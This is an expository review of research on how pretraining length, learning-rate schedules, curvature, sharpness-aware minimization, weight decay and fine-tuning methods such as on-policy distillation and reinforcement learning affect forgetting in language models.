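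An independent group has reproduced the OLMo-1B result. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned its checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and TULU and saw performance decline with longer pretraining, as before. They then tried two ways of mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning, a remedy that Springer and colleagues had suggested but not tested. One kept a fixed share of pretraining text throughout. The other minimised

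(1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss,

where α rose steadily from 0 to 1, so that the pretraining text faded out. Both reduced the decline. With the gradual version, performance held steady or even improved with longer pretraining, and the best result on TULU came from the final checkpoint.

So the last checkpoint was still the best starting point for TULU, but the abrupt switch to new data erased its advantage. A developer who has the pretraining data may not need to stop pretraining early. Many people who fine-tune open models don't have that data, however, so the original warning still applies to them.

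*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) only partly supports this finding. It fine-tuned checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and tested them on held-out examples and on a different chat dataset. With longer pretraining, the loss kept falling on the held-out examples but levelled off or rose slightly on the other dataset. In a comparison of chat answers, models from late checkpoints won nearly 50% of the time against the model from the final one, so they were about equally good. This doesn't clearly show the AlpacaEval decline, though such a comparison could easily miss a gap of 3%.

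*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) measures sensitivity differently, by slightly disturbing a fine-tuning run and checking how far the result diverges from that of an undisturbed run. Longer pretraining could increase this divergence in OLMo, fine-tuned on school maths problems, and in MultiBERT, an older kind of language model. Small image networks instead became more stable with longer pretraining. The image results count against the idea that sensitivity always grows with longer pretraining, unless those networks were still at an early stage.

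More pretraining clearly helped a model learn in another case. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) tested three checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, an open model, on a series of increasingly hard reasoning problems. The checkpoint pretrained on 210 billion tokens reached stage 24 with about a ninth of the computation needed by the one pretrained on 2.1 billion. It reached stage 57 within the budget, while the checkpoints with 2.1 and 21 billion tokens both stopped at 27. But 210 billion tokens is only 150 per parameter for this model, far short of the point where OLMo-1B's results began to worsen, so more pretraining would still be expected to help. The test also measured how fast the model learned something new, not what it forgot.

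### Tokens or schedule?

The learning-rate schedule still makes it hard to draw advice from the public checkpoints. OLMo-1B's 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint comes from the middle of a run, whereas a developer who planned to stop there would first lower the learning rate to its final value. In *EvoLM* (2025), models trained from start to finish on 20 or 40 billion tokens did better on general tasks and maths than checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run. A finished 2.3-trillion-token OLMo-1B would probably also have better base scores than the checkpoint, but it might be more fragile. Nobody has compared such a model with the 3-trillion-token one.

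Rofin and colleagues found that forgetting grew in later checkpoints of several models with one to three billion parameters, which extends the pattern beyond OLMo-1B. But they attribute it more to the falling learning rate than to the number of tokens, and they left larger models to future work.

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, is a separate check because it also changes every weight a little. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), rounding error jumped when the learning rate fell at the end of training, and it reached about the same level after 10 billion tokens as after 100 billion. A simple effect of token count is hard to reconcile with this result.

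Springer and colleagues' small models remove only part of this difficulty. Each run ended at a learning rate of zero, so the final rate cannot explain the differences between them. But the rate fell gradually over the whole run, following a cosine curve, so training on more tokens also meant taking more steps at low rates. The quantization experiments fit this concern, since robustness varied with the length of training under a cosine schedule, although changing the peak learning rate had a larger effect. Separating the two causes would require pretraining models on very different amounts of text at a constant learning rate, lowering the rate over the same number of steps at the end, and then fine-tuning them all.

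## Pretraining for flatness: curvature as a cause of forgetting

OLMo-1B's late checkpoints may have been fragile because of the extra tokens or because of the falling learning rate. Either way, some property of their weights made a given change more damaging. The main candidate is curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. If a model sits at the bottom of a valley in the loss, the same change to its weights raises the loss much less when the valley is wide than when it is narrow. Pretraining settings affect the valley's shape, so researchers have chosen settings that should make it flatter and checked whether the model then forgets less.

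### Half the squared distance times the curvature

Let θ stand for the base model's weights, Δ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and L for the loss on pretraining text. If Δ is small, the loss after fine-tuning is roughly

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how each slope changes as each weight moves. Long pretraining leaves the overall slope close to zero, so the middle term nearly vanishes. The last term depends on the length of the change, ‖Δ‖, and on the curvature in its direction, κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖². This gives

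forgetting ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ.

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) derived this for networks trained on one task after another, in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*. They also derived an upper limit on forgetting by replacing κ with the curvature in the most curved direction. Forgetting reaches that limit only if the new task moves the weights in exactly that direction, which is unlikely when there are billions of directions. The average curvature over all directions, which is proportional to the trace of H (the sum of its diagonal entries), is therefore often a better guide. Researchers use "sharpness" for the largest curvature, the trace, and the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, so two papers that report sharpness may have measured different things.

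The trace also determines the average damage from small random noise. In the linear network that Springer and colleagues analysed, every feature the network learns adds to the trace, so its progressive sensitivity to noise is the same thing as rising curvature.

The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the better of two base models can end up worse.

| | Shorter pretraining | Longer pretraining |
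| --- | --- | --- |
| Base loss | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| Curvature in the direction of the change | 10 | 30 |
| Loss after a change with squared distance 0.01 | 3.05 | 3.10 |
| Loss after a change with squared distance 0.0025 | 3.0125 | 2.9875 |

After the larger change, the model with longer pretraining no longer performs better. If the weights move half as far, the damage falls to a quarter and that model performs better again. The two models perform equally well at a squared distance of 0.005. This is why catastrophic overtraining can appear at a high fine-tuning learning rate and disappear at a low one.

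The approximation treats the curvature as constant along the whole path, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it can be arbitrarily bad when the weights move far. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) points out that the upper limit is then uninformative, yet it found that sharpness still correlated with forgetting in such networks. Sharpness may therefore predict forgetting for reasons the formula does not capture. The approximation can also fail because the gradient is near zero only for pretraining text as a whole. A model can be at a minimum of the loss for web text but not for arithmetic, in which case the middle term matters.

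Another difficulty is that networks that compute the same function can have different curvature, depending on how they are scaled across their weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the product ab should be 1. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function. But with a loss of ½(ab − 1)², the trace of the Hessian is a² + b², which is 2 for the first setting and just over 100 for the second.

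### How the learning rate limits sharpness

Take a single weight at a distance x from the bottom of a valley with curvature λ. The loss is ½λx² and its slope is λx, so a step of gradient descent at learning rate η moves the weight to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

If ηλ is below 1, each step moves the weight towards the bottom of the valley. If it is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots but still ends up closer than before. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last and the weight leaves the valley. Gradient descent is therefore stable only where the curvature λ is below 2/η. This limit is 200 at a learning rate η of 0.01, and 2,000 at 0.001.

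In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and others found that when a network is trained by gradient descent, its largest curvature tends to rise to about this limit, 2/η, and then hover there, a state known as the edge of stability. Lowering the learning rate η raises the limit, so the curvature can grow larger. Language models may not follow this exact rule, because they train on random batches with optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight.

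Rofin and colleagues tested whether sharpness follows the learning rate in five language models with public checkpoints. The largest curvature of such models takes too much computation to measure directly, so they added a little random noise to the weights and measured how much the next-token predictions changed, using KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). On a model small enough to compute both, this estimate followed the true sharpness closely.

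Sharpness rose during pretraining. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, with decay only near the end. Their sharpness stayed level until the learning rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If token count alone caused the damage, the damage should have grown during the constant phase too.

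A direct test did not confirm this. Rofin and colleagues resumed SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, either at a constant learning rate or with the rate decaying to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the runs were too short or that their substitute for the original training data disturbed them, and they do not claim to have shown causation.

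Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with one and eight billion parameters from scratch and varied only the learning-rate schedule. In the one-billion-parameter models, schedules with a decay produced two to three times the sharpness of a constant rate. The constant rate gave worse base models, with a loss 0.07 higher than the best alternative at one billion parameters and 0.13 higher at eight billion. But after SFT, the constant-rate models beat the best decayed ones by 0.3 and 1.1 points respectively on an average of instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness.

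The result held after two trillion tokens of pretraining, where the smaller model's advantage was 0.7 points. These gains are modest, and the average reflects both what the model learned in fine-tuning and what it retained. Across the smaller model's schedules, higher sharpness correlated with lower scores after SFT (−0.709), but there were only a handful of schedules to compare.

### Larger steps in fine-tuning

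Rofin and colleagues also investigated why higher fine-tuning learning rates do more damage at equal SFT loss. For each layer, they found the main directions in which activations vary and measured the angle between the base model's directions and the fine-tuned model's. At any given SFT loss, the angle was larger for models trained at higher rates.

To explain this, the researchers examined individual training steps at points between the old weights and the new ones. The features rotated roughly in proportion to the distance covered, but the loss fell more and more slowly. Suppose a full step lowers the loss by 10 units and rotates the features by 10, while a half step lowers the loss by 7 and rotates them by 5. Lowering the loss by 70 then takes either seven full steps, with 70 units of rotation, or ten half steps, with 50. Starting from a later, sharper checkpoint had the same effect as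 raising the learning rate.

However, larger steps may have moved the weights further even at equal SFT loss. The formula would then predict more forgetting even if rotation played no special role.

Rofin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a diagonal network, a toy model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of 100 inputs. Each weight is the product of two trainable numbers. Some inputs matter only for the pretraining task, some only for the fine-tuning task and some for both. Because there are fewer fine-tuning examples than weights, many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly. A small learning rate led to a solution near the starting point that kept much of what the network had learned in pretraining, while a large one led to a solution that had lost more of the weights needed only for the pretraining task. With the learning rate fixed and the starting sharpness varied,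 the network that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more.

In this toy model, sharpness affects which solution fine-tuning finds, whereas in the formula it determines how much forgetting a given change in the weights causes. The toy model also suggests a drawback of small steps. A network that keeps weights the new task does not need must cancel their effect on the training examples, and may fail to cancel it on new ones. Rofin and colleagues compared models by training loss, so they do not recommend a particular balance between forgetting and performance on new examples.

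### Sharpness-aware pretraining

Watts and colleagues tried to make models flatter on purpose with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each step, SAM first moves the weights a short distance uphill, in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It calculates the gradient there, returns to the original weights and applies that gradient to them:

ε = ρ × g / ‖g‖

new weights = θ − η × (gradient at θ + ε).

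The setting ρ fixes the length of the uphill move ε. The gradient at the uphill point is about g + Hε, which is the ordinary gradient g plus a term that depends on the curvature H. This term pushes the weights away from regions where the loss curves sharply. SAM needs two gradient calculations per step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

The researchers did more than 80 pretraining runs on models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters, and more than 3,500 fine-tuning runs on code, maths, instructions and music. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text. A method can reduce forgetting simply by learning less, so they tried many fine-tuning learning rates and compared models at equal loss on the fine-tuning data.

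SAM's largest reduction in forgetting was 80%, in a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on code. Fine-tuning raised the model's pretraining loss by about 0.5 when it had been pretrained with AdamW, the standard optimizer, and by about 0.1 when it had been pretrained with SAM. The benefit was smallest for instruction data, perhaps because those data resemble the web text used in pretraining. The benefit grew with longer pretraining, as expected if SAM counteracts progressive sensitivity.

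Watts and colleagues found that SAM models forgot less than other models with the same base loss, which suggests that SAM does more than slow training down, an effect that would amount to stopping early. SAM also reduced forgetting when fine-tuning already used Kirkpatrick and colleagues' penalty on changing important weights.

Two changes that need less compute also reduced forgetting. The first was raising the peak learning rate, which kept reducing forgetting up to the highest rate tested, ten times the rate that gave the best base model. The second was shortening the annealing period, the phase at the end of training when the learning rate falls. Annealing over the last 20% of training gave the best base loss, but the shortest period tested, 5%, gave the least forgetting.

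Since annealing matters so much, the researchers also tried using SAM in that phase alone. In a small model, this kept much of the benefit for about 10% more computation. They then took OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on four trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with either AdamW or SAM. The AdamW version averaged 43.2 across ten benchmarks and the SAM version 42.9. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of maths problems, the SAM version lost 31% less performance than the AdamW version. It lost 22% less after fine-tuning on another maths dataset and 35% less after fine-tuning on instructions.

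SAM did not reduce forgetting at this scale on MusicPile, a collection of texts about music, although it had helped the small models a lot on the same dataset. SAM flattens the loss without any information about which way fine-tuning will later move the weights, so it could miss the directions that matter for a particular dataset.

### Damage from rounding

4-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of 16 values, multiplied by a scale shared across a block of weights. It is a useful test of the curvature explanation because it changes the weights without training the model, so a model cannot do well just by learning less.

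In the small models, rounding to 4 bits raised the loss much more after long pretraining. At the largest token counts, SAM cut this rise to between a third and a half of what it was without SAM. Higher peak learning rates and shorter annealing also helped.

When quantized to 4 bits, OLMo-2-1B lost 40% less of its average score if it had been trained with SAM instead of AdamW. The 4-bit SAM model scored 40.6, compared with 38.9 for the AdamW model. Most of that gap comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, where the AdamW model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. Without GSM8K, the SAM model's average score fell about 17% less. SAM protected multi-step arithmetic strikingly well, but the 40% figure overstates the average benefit for other abilities, and it comes from one run with each optimizer.

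### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and developers commonly set its strength to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to four billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including reasoning, common sense and safety.

For a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter, the default strength gave the lowest base loss, 2.609. Strengths of 0.3 and 1.0 raised it to 2.621 and 2.706, but both gave noticeably better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, with 0.3 the best of the three. With only 20 tokens per parameter, a strength of 1.0 was best after fine-tuning.

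Here too, the better base model gave the worse final one, but this is not evidence for the curvature formula. Han and colleagues measured how well models learned new tasks, not what they forgot. They suggest that stronger decay makes information in the activations easier to separate, simplifies the attention layers and reduces overfitting to the pretraining text. They did not examine sharpness as a cause. Weight decay might even increase curvature in some layers, because a change of fixed size is proportionally larger when the weights are small.

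### Do overtrained models learn worse or forget more?

Researchers disagree about how overtraining harms a model. Springer and colleagues say it makes models harder to fine-tune, although in OLMo-1B this held for fine-tuning on instructions but not on questions about images. Rofin and colleagues say overtrained models learn new data more readily and therefore forget faster. The curvature formula does not settle the disagreement because it covers only the loss on the old data.

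In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) found that long training slows new learning. They trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on eight languages in rotation, switching languages every five billion tokens. After each round they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and recorded how fast its loss fell. Early rounds usually helped, except in the smallest models. Every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly, but larger models took longer to reach that point.

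Three small models also declined when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so changing languages was not the only cause. The learning rate stayed constant after a brief warm-up, so the number of tokens can matter without learning-rate decay, at least for learning speed. The researchers measured the size of the weights, the share of nearly inactive neurons and the behaviour of the attention layers, but none of these consistently tracked the decline.

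From these models they estimated when the decline begins:

number of five-billion-token blocks = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × (number of parameters)^0.8269.

For one billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, not far from where OLMo-1B began to do worse. For seven billion, it gives about nine trillion tokens, which is consistent with Springer and colleagues finding no overtraining in OLMo-7B at three trillion. The agreement is suggestive, but it relies on extrapolating the formula well beyond the largest model tested. The formula also predicts how fast a model learns a new language over billions of tokens, whereas OLMo-1B had a short round of instruction training.

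Each description could be right about a different stage of fine-tuning. Patil and colleagues argue that an abrupt switch to new data can destroy old features that the new task also needs. A model might then fit its instruction examples quickly and still write worse answers, because good answers depend on knowledge and reasoning that the switch damaged. Measuring training speed, old abilities and performance on new examples at the same checkpoints would show whether this happens.

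### Is flatness what protects the model?

The controlled experiments show that pretraining settings affect what a model keeps. Watts and colleagues changed the optimizer, peak learning rate or annealing length and held the other main settings fixed, so the differences in forgetting probably result from those changes. It is harder to show that flatness is the reason, because each setting also affects what the model learns and how it represents what it has learned.

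Mirzadeh and colleagues studied a similar problem in small image networks. On each of two successive tasks, they used either ordinary training or a recipe meant to produce flatter minima. Using the flatter recipe on the first task cut forgetting of that task by about 75%, and using it only on the second task cut forgetting by about 36%. The formula can explain both results, because the recipe can reduce both the curvature of the old task's loss and the distance the weights move for the new task. But the recipe included dropout and different learning rates and batch sizes, any of which could have reduced forgetting in another way.

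Watts and colleagues came closer to testing the explanation. They measured curvature in the direction that fine-tuning on code took. This curvature rose with longer pretraining, but more slowly with SAM, and higher peak learning rates also reduced it. Watts and colleagues then used the formula to predict the loss after fine-tuning and compared the prediction with the actual loss.

The formula usually predicted too much forgetting. It was fairly accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates and after short pretraining, but much less accurate for heavily pretrained AdamW models and large fine-tuning steps, where forgetting most needs an explanation. Watts and colleagues treat the prediction as a rough upper limit on forgetting, which SAM lowers. Lowering an upper limit does not necessarily reduce forgetting itself, so the measurements support a role for curvature but do not explain the size of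 the benefit.

A cleaner test would change a model's curvature without changing its outputs. This is possible in the network with weights a and b, and also in attention layers, which contain pairs of matrices where one can be multiplied by ten and the other divided by ten. Fine-tuning the original and rescaled models with the same settings would show whether a change in curvature can increase forgetting when both start with identical abilities. The experimenter would also have to track how far each matrix moved, because rescaling changes the gradients as well as the curvature.

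## A company assistant that forgot how to follow instructions

People who fine-tune somebody else's model have no control over its pretraining. They control only their own data and training method, which also affect how much the model forgets. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, describes a typical case. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them. This open model has about eight billion parameters and already followed instructions well. The company tested the model's knowledge with questions about the documents, and its instruction following with IFEval, a benchmark of requests that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required format.

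| Model | Questions about documents | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone more than doubled the knowledge score and nearly halved the instruction-following score.

Thinking Machines could not mix in pretraining text, which had helped OLMo-1B, because it did not have Qwen's. Instead it mixed in chat data, made by having Qwen3-8B answer prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions. These answers preserved chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. With 30% chat data, the model kept most of its instruction following but learned less about the company. No proportion kept the instruction-following score at its original 85%, and even training on chat data alone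 lowered it. Thinking Machines also tried LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The model then learned fewer facts and still got worse at following instructions.

### Repairing the model with its earlier self

On-policy data are text sampled from the model being trained. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model. On-policy distillation combines the two:

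1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. For each token, the training program subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the logarithm of the student's.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with a positive difference less likely and tokens with a negative difference more likely.

If the student assigns a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher assigns it 0.05, the penalty is ln(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3. If the student assigns 0.2 and the teacher assigns 0.4, the penalty is about −0.7, which counts as a reward. Averaged over the student's own answers, the penalty is the KL divergence between student and teacher, which is zero when they behave identically.

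SFT also gives feedback on every token, but on text that someone else wrote, so the model gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers but usually gives each answer a single score. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a small model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's feedback penalises the tokens that start the mistaken lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because that is predictable from what came before.

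For the company assistant, the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B and the prompts came from Tulu 3. This stage used no company documents. It brought the IFEval score back to 83%, and the knowledge score rose from 36% to 41%.

### Had the skill survived?

The recovery is only weak evidence that document training had merely suppressed the skill. Thinking Machines reports distillation results only for the model that still scored 79%, which regained four of the six points it had lost. It would be more interesting to know whether the model that scored 45% could recover as easily.

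The teacher also had the missing skill and demonstrated it on thousands of general instructions. Zheng and colleagues could test their retrained model on questions left out of the retraining data. But instruction following is a general skill, so it is harder here to separate what the teacher taught from what the student already had.

A fast recovery also would not settle whether the 45% model had kept the ability to follow instructions, because distillation can quickly teach a model something it never learned in earlier fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, Thinking Machines used reinforcement learning to improve the maths of the base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, then distilled the improved model into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, where reinforcement learning had needed 70. A better test would distil the original Qwen3-8B into both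 the 45% model and the base model, and compare how many steps each needs to reach 83%.

### Forgetting as drift in the outputs

The model's own chat answers may have protected it better than a stronger model's because training on them moved its outputs less. On this explanation, the further training moves a model's outputs, the more the model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) developed this idea in *RL's Razor* by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. With each method they trained dozens of models at different settings. At the same score on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their other abilities.

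The researchers measured drift with the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned one, on prompts from the new task:

KL = Σ p₀(y) × ln(p₀(y) / p(y)).

Here p₀(y) is the starting model's probability for an answer y, p(y) is the fine-tuned model's, and the sum covers all possible answers.

An invented example shows why reinforcement learning tends to keep this number small. Suppose a question has four possible answers, two of which, A and B, are right. One copy of the model trains on its own answers, with a reward for right ones. Another trains by SFT on examples from a person who always writes B. Both stop training when they are right 90% of the time.

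| | Starting model | On-policy training | SFT on answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (right) | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| B (right) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| C (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| D (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL from starting model | 0 | 0.51 | 1.42 |

In this idealised case, on-policy training raises both right answers by the same factor, 1.8, so A remains four times as likely as B. SFT has to move nearly all of A's probability to B, although A was already right. If the person had written A every time and the model had ended at 0.85 for A and 0.05 for B, the divergence would have been only 0.57. So SFT can also stay close to the starting model if its examples resemble what the model would have written.

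Shenfeld and colleagues proved a version of this. If a model samples answers and keeps only the right ones, the kept answers follow the distribution closest to the model's current one among all distributions that are always right. Under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards also ends at the always-right solution closest to the starting model. The proofs measure KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the new model to the old, but both directions would rank the two groups of answers in the example in the same order.

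To test whether drift predicts forgetting, the researchers pretrained a small network on pictures of digits and clothing, then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a right answer for an even picture, so many different solutions were possible. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothing. Plotted against KL divergence, forgetting followed the same curve for SFT and reinforcement learning, and KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, it accounted for 71%.

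The researchers also worked out which labels would solve the even-or-odd task with the least KL divergence. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers deliberately changed the KL divergence, and forgetting changed with it.

How far the weights moved predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure of distance. A measure that emphasised movements that matter for the old task, much as the curvature formula does, reached only 0.58. This is some evidence against curvature as an explanation, though the weights may have moved too far for the formula to hold. The two explanations also overlap, because for a small change in the weights, KL divergence is roughly half the squared distance times a curvature measured on the new task's inputs.

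Thinking Machines suggested a different reason why instruction following might be fragile, citing work in which reinforcement learning changed only a small part of a network. Shenfeld and colleagues traced such sparse changes to rounding, because their training stored weights in a low-precision number format that loses very small updates. When they used more precise numbers, the models performed identically and the changes were no longer sparse.

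Drift on the new task is convenient to measure because nobody has to list the model's old abilities in advance. But it is not obvious why a change in its answers about chemistry should predict damage to its coding, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain the link.

### When a larger drift does less damage

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but in their results forgetting was less closely linked to KL divergence. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of one to eight billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. This figure is not directly comparable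 with Shenfeld and colleagues' 71%, because the 71% comes from fitting a curve rather than a straight line, and because Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence from only 100 examples per task.

In Chen and colleagues' detailed results for two small models, KL divergence separates reinforcement learning from SFT well, but is a poor guide to which SFT dataset will do less harm. Reinforcement learning produced the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. The paper also compared SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model with SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. In four of the six combinations, the dataset that produced the larger divergence caused less forgetting. For example, when the smaller Qwen model was trained on general knowledge, it lost 14.0 points with its own answers, at a divergence of 3.0, and 11.9 points with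 the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, at a divergence of 9.2.

These results also show that training a model on its own answers does not prevent forgetting if those answers are out of date. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own answers, its IFEval score fell. At the first step, the data match the model, so the average update should be zero. But each batch is a small random sample, so the actual update shifts the model slightly. After that, the fixed answers come from an earlier version of the model and are no longer on-policy. On-policy distillation avoids this by sampling new answers throughout training. Chen and colleagues found that sampling new answers only at the start of each epoch, or pass through the data, often left little or no forgetting.

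Both groups tried to isolate what protects a model from forgetting during reinforcement learning, and the common factor was fresh samples from the model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether the protection came from learning from wrong answers, which SFT does not do. Reinforcement learning without the wrong answers still caused little forgetting, and adding wrong answers to a method that used fixed data did not help. Chen and colleagues removed the usual penalty on KL divergence from reinforcement learning, which made little difference in most cases.

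However, on-policy training does not always reduce forgetting. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues represented old knowledge and a new task as two peaks in a probability curve. If the model started with a separate peak that could move towards the new task, on-policy training barely changed the old one, although the model began to forget as the new task moved further away. If the model had only one peak to cover both, on-policy training caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. It is unclear how closely either case resembles a language model.

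### How much of the damage is poor tuning?

In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the forgetting in these comparisons came from badly chosen settings. They repeated one of Chen and colleagues' worst cases, training Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. GRPO in the table is the form of reinforcement learning that both groups used.

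| Method | Learning rate | Examples per step | Change on MMLU | Change in other abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT, earlier settings | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 128 | +9.34 | −33.00 |
| SFT, new settings | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | +12.13 | +0.55 |
| GRPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | +11.95 | −1.22 |

With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT learned more and forgot nothing on average. Both SFT runs went through Chen and colleagues' 12,000 training examples twice, so the smaller batches raised the number of steps from about 190 to 1,500. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps rose from about 0.009 to 0.015, ignoring learning rate decay, so less training does not explain why the second run forgot less. That run took many more, smaller steps, which fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that large steps rotate a model's features more for the same progress.

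Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate with more epochs. Their models forgot less but never learned the new task as well. They used SFT on the starting model's own answers and kept the batches large, which may explain why they missed the better settings. Their paper gives the original learning rate for the 8B model as 5 × 10⁻⁶, but Joshi and colleagues took 5 × 10⁻⁵ from the released training script. The higher rate is probably the one Chen and colleagues used, since it produced a drop of 33 points, close to the 38.5 they reported.

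Even with tuned settings, SFT sometimes learned less and forgot more than on-policy training. When Joshi and colleagues trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on MMLU, tuned SFT gained 6.2 points and lost 2.7 elsewhere, while GRPO gained 8.7 and lost 0.1. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the American bar exam. The best SFT settings lost 9.9 points on average across nine other abilities, while self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method, lost 5.4 and learned slightly more. In this method, a slowly updated copy of the model is given the example answer and acts as a teacher, guiding the student model's own attempts.

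The averages also hide losses in instruction following, the skill that Thinking Machines' assistant lost. After SFT on chemistry questions, Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score fell by 9 points, but its average fell by only 1.4, partly because its coding score rose. After the bar exam training, the IFEval score fell by 23 points with either method. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests in which the model writes a free answer, and by 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests. The model may therefore have kept much of its knowledge but become worse at producing an answer in the required form.

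Joshi and colleagues refute the claim that SFT must forget badly because its data come from outside the model, but not the output-drift explanation, which allows SFT to forget little if it stays close to the starting model. They looked for warning signs during training, but neither how far the weights moved nor the training loss distinguished the harmful runs. KL divergence on the new task is the obvious signal to check next.

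### A 33-point loss and a gentler rate that did worse

Two other results from 2026 seem to conflict with this advice. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, October 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found an average loss of 33.2 points in general abilities. Sixteen were popular public models trained for maths or coding, and the researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals.

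The 33.2-point loss is an average over eleven scores, two of which come from the three nutrition models. Those two fell by 75 and 76 points, and without them the average loss is 23.7. That is still large, but it comes from models that other people released, presumably after tuning them for maths or code. Joshi and colleagues measured how much SFT can preserve when someone chooses the settings for that purpose, so both results can be true.

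The nutrition models' failure is harder to blame on poor tuning, because Tang and colleagues trained them at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, the same rate that protected Llama. However, they went through 40,000 meal descriptions ten times, with 256 examples per step. The prompt included an instruction to flag requests that had nothing to do with food, but every training example contained a real meal, so the models never had to follow it. After training, Qwen3-8B flagged such requests 10.7% of the time, down from 99.6%, and otherwise invented a meal. This test measures whether a narrow habit spreads to inputs missing from the training data, which a lower learning rate may do little to prevent.

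To fix the problem, Tang and colleagues left the fine-tuned model unchanged and showed its answer to the original model, which then wrote the final reply. This kept general abilities within 2.2 points of the original model's on average, but required running two models.

The other result comes from *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), in which Ren, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 long solutions to maths problems. The model's IFEval score started at 64.2 and fell further at the lower learning rate. After one epoch, it was 54.3 at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 40.5 at 1 × 10⁻⁵.

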